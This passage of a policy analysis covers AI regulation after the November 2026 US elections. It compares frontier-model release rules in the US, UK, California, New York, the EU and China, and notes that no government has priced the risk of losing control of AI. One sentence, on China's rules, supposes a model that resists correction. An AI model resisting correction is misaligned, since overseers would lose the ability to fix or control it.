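Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Candidates had promised to investigate AI companies and restrict data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also lists six governorships that changed from Republican to Democratic, so states may now act faster than Congress.

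The first moves in Congress were modest. More than two dozen members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate the causes of AI incidents. Representative Lori Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure for automated AI research, and to override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes. Some future committee chairs were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

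The election changed control of Congress, but federal requirements for AI developers remained the same as of early December. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and no official in his administration has publicly accepted that the risk of losing control of AI justifies a binding federal limit.

### What other governments require

The table compares what governments require companies to do before releasing a new frontier model, because political speeches are a poor guide to where a government stands.

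| Government | Main duty before release | Power to block a release | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | None, though developers may offer early access | None in the June order | Permissive |
| United Kingdom | None, though developers may agree to tests | None specific to frontier models | Permissive |
| California | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | None in the frontier law, only fines | Permissive, with disclosure |
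| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | None in the frontier law, only fines | Permissive, with disclosure |
| European Union | Assess and reduce the most serious risks | Can restrict or withdraw a model already on sale | Moderately precautionary |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register, if the public will use the service | Yes | Precautionary for public services, permissive for training |

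The EU has the strictest of these rules on misalignment. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train counts as a source of "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers that sign a voluntary code on how to comply must assess four risks, including loss of control. But developers don't need the EU's permission to release a model, and the law may not cover a system used only inside an American laboratory.

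The EU has been more lenient about high-risk uses of AI than about the most capable models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It kept the rules for the most capable models on schedule, which was the right choice because irreversible harm is most likely to come from those models.

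The British government has some of the world's best AI testers but almost no power to make companies submit models to them. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has not passed them. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, so Anthropic could decline to submit Mythos 5.1. This policy is likely to produce evidence but unlikely to stop a release.

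China presents its approach as balancing development and security. Its rules of August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. This is closer to how states license medicines than any Western policy is. But the rules mostly concern political content, privacy and discrimination, and they exempt research and internal use. A Chinese company could comply with them and still train a model that resists correction. A government framework from 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance.

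American states differ more than the table shows. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that its rules were based on models' size and cost, without regard to how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, which is partly why the July attack fell outside the law.

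New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an office to oversee developers. The version that legislators first passed would also have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has prohibited AI systems from providing therapy since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000, although licensed therapists may still use them for paperwork. The ban is precautionary, because the state didn't wait for proof that every such product was harmful, but it doesn't apply to the training of frontier models.

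### No official price for loss of control

No government is known to have published an analysis that estimates the probability and cost of losing control of an AI system and compares them with the cost of preventing it. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment comes closest in form. It estimated what companies would pay to comply with the AI Act but described most of the benefits, such as safety and the protection of rights, in words. The EU later added rules for general-purpose models without a new assessment. The assessment accompanying the British government's 2023 white paper covered several regulatory options but also did not estimate the cost of losing control.

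In the United States, agencies normally have to estimate the costs and benefits of a major regulation. The requirement doesn't apply to a president's own orders or to a voluntary accord, so none of the decisions of 2025 and 2026 triggered it. Congress did ask for an assessment of global catastrophic risks in 2022, and a RAND research centre wrote the report for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. The centre could draw on the geological record for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but it had no comparable record for AI and discussed that risk largely in words.

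Officials have used indirect measures to help decide which models deserve attention. The EU and California count the calculations used in training, because a developer can measure them in advance. The NSA tests models' hacking ability. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. None of these indicates how much delay or expense a precaution is worth.

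Officials could have roughly compared the costs and benefits of a longer review in May. Anthropic's six-week training delay might cost it as much as $2.7 billion in sales, so the extra 60 days in the cancelled draft might have cost a leading developer about $4 billion. If the longer review cut the risk of a model causing a $500 billion disaster by a tenth, it would break even if the chance of that disaster was 8% without the longer review. For a $10 trillion disaster, the figure would be 0.4%. An official who considered only ordinary cyberattacks could reasonably have preferred 30 days, while one who considered anything much worse could reasonably have preferred 90. Nobody in the administration is known to have published such a comparison, so outsiders can't tell which harms it had in mind.

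### Why governments chose as they did

Visible incidents best explain when governments acted. ChatGPT led European legislators to add rules for general-purpose models, and China issued its rules less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. The June order came eight weeks after Mythos, and the accord came eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Both of these American responses addressed the kind of danger that had just appeared. California doesn't fit this pattern, because it passed SB 53 before either of those two incidents. Incidents also don't explain how strict a response is, since the worst one led to voluntary promises.

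Fear of losing to rivals fits what American officials have said throughout, from the January 2025 order to Clayton's interview, and some players in Two Moonshots reasoned the same way even though they had no election to win. It fits the officials' actions less well. By May 2026 the administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments to China. The government rejected a voluntary safety test to protect its lead over China, yet it was willing to sell China the hardware needed to catch up. Even if the fear is sincere, it was not strong enough to override a commercial interest.

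Lobbying explains that combination better. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the chip sales for months, and technology executives called Trump the night before he cancelled the order. The timing is strong evidence, although Trump might have had doubts anyway. But he signed a similar order twelve days later, so lobbying seems only to have shortened the review and delayed it slightly. The industry was also divided. OpenAI praised the June order, and the head of Anthropic now wants a stricter law than any government has proposed.

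More than 40 chief executives of European companies asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The European Commission refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses. Its official reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. That was true, so lobbying may have mattered less than it appears to.

Public opinion explains little about federal policy before November. When a survey on 15 and 16 September asked 1,007 likely voters "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation (*Trump and AI*, 2026). Even among Republicans, 73% chose safety. Two weeks later the president signed an accord with no legal force. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was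 developing "too fast".

These answers show a clear preference but not how much people would give up for it. The September survey was an online panel with a margin of error of four points, which hardly matters when the gap is 64 points. The wording matters more, because respondents chose between two attractive words without being told of any drawbacks, such as a delayed medicine or a Chinese lead in AI. A question about a specific rule and its drawbacks would probably have divided them more evenly.

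In exit polls from the 2026 elections, NBC found that AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choice of more than half of voters, and *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for a similar share. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. All three findings can be right, because a voter may consider AI important and still decide on another issue. A separate analysis by CBS News (2026) attributes the result mainly to the economy and disapproval of Trump.

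Voters were much clearer about data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Earlier CBS polling linked the opposition to worries about the environment and resources. Opposing a data centre because it is noisy or may raise electricity bills does not imply support for safety tests of frontier models. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told a *Newsweek* event that voters were angry about a world "less and less in their control", and that few had a specific complaint about AI. Legislators therefore have public support for doing something, but not for any particular policy.

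Much American policy consists of orders and voluntary promises because institutions can block legislation. Congress passed neither a national safety law nor a ban on state laws, so presidents used the powers they already had, and a successor could quickly revoke Biden's order. A European law needs the agreement of member states and the European Parliament, so it is slow to pass and equally slow to repeal. This is one reason the Commission sought a delay rather than repeal. In California and New York, governors used a veto or the threat of one to remove the strictest parts of bills that legislators had passed.

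The British government had a large majority in Parliament and could have passed a law on frontier AI, so vetoes don't explain its decision not to. It more probably wanted investment and good relations with Washington. China's leaders also face few formal obstacles, and they chose to control what chatbots tell the public while leaving the training of frontier models largely alone.

In the next Congress, Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. They would need 11 more senators and about 31 more House members to override a presidential veto. But committee chairs can issue subpoenas without the president's consent, so Congress will probably get more information about AI incidents well before it can stop a model.
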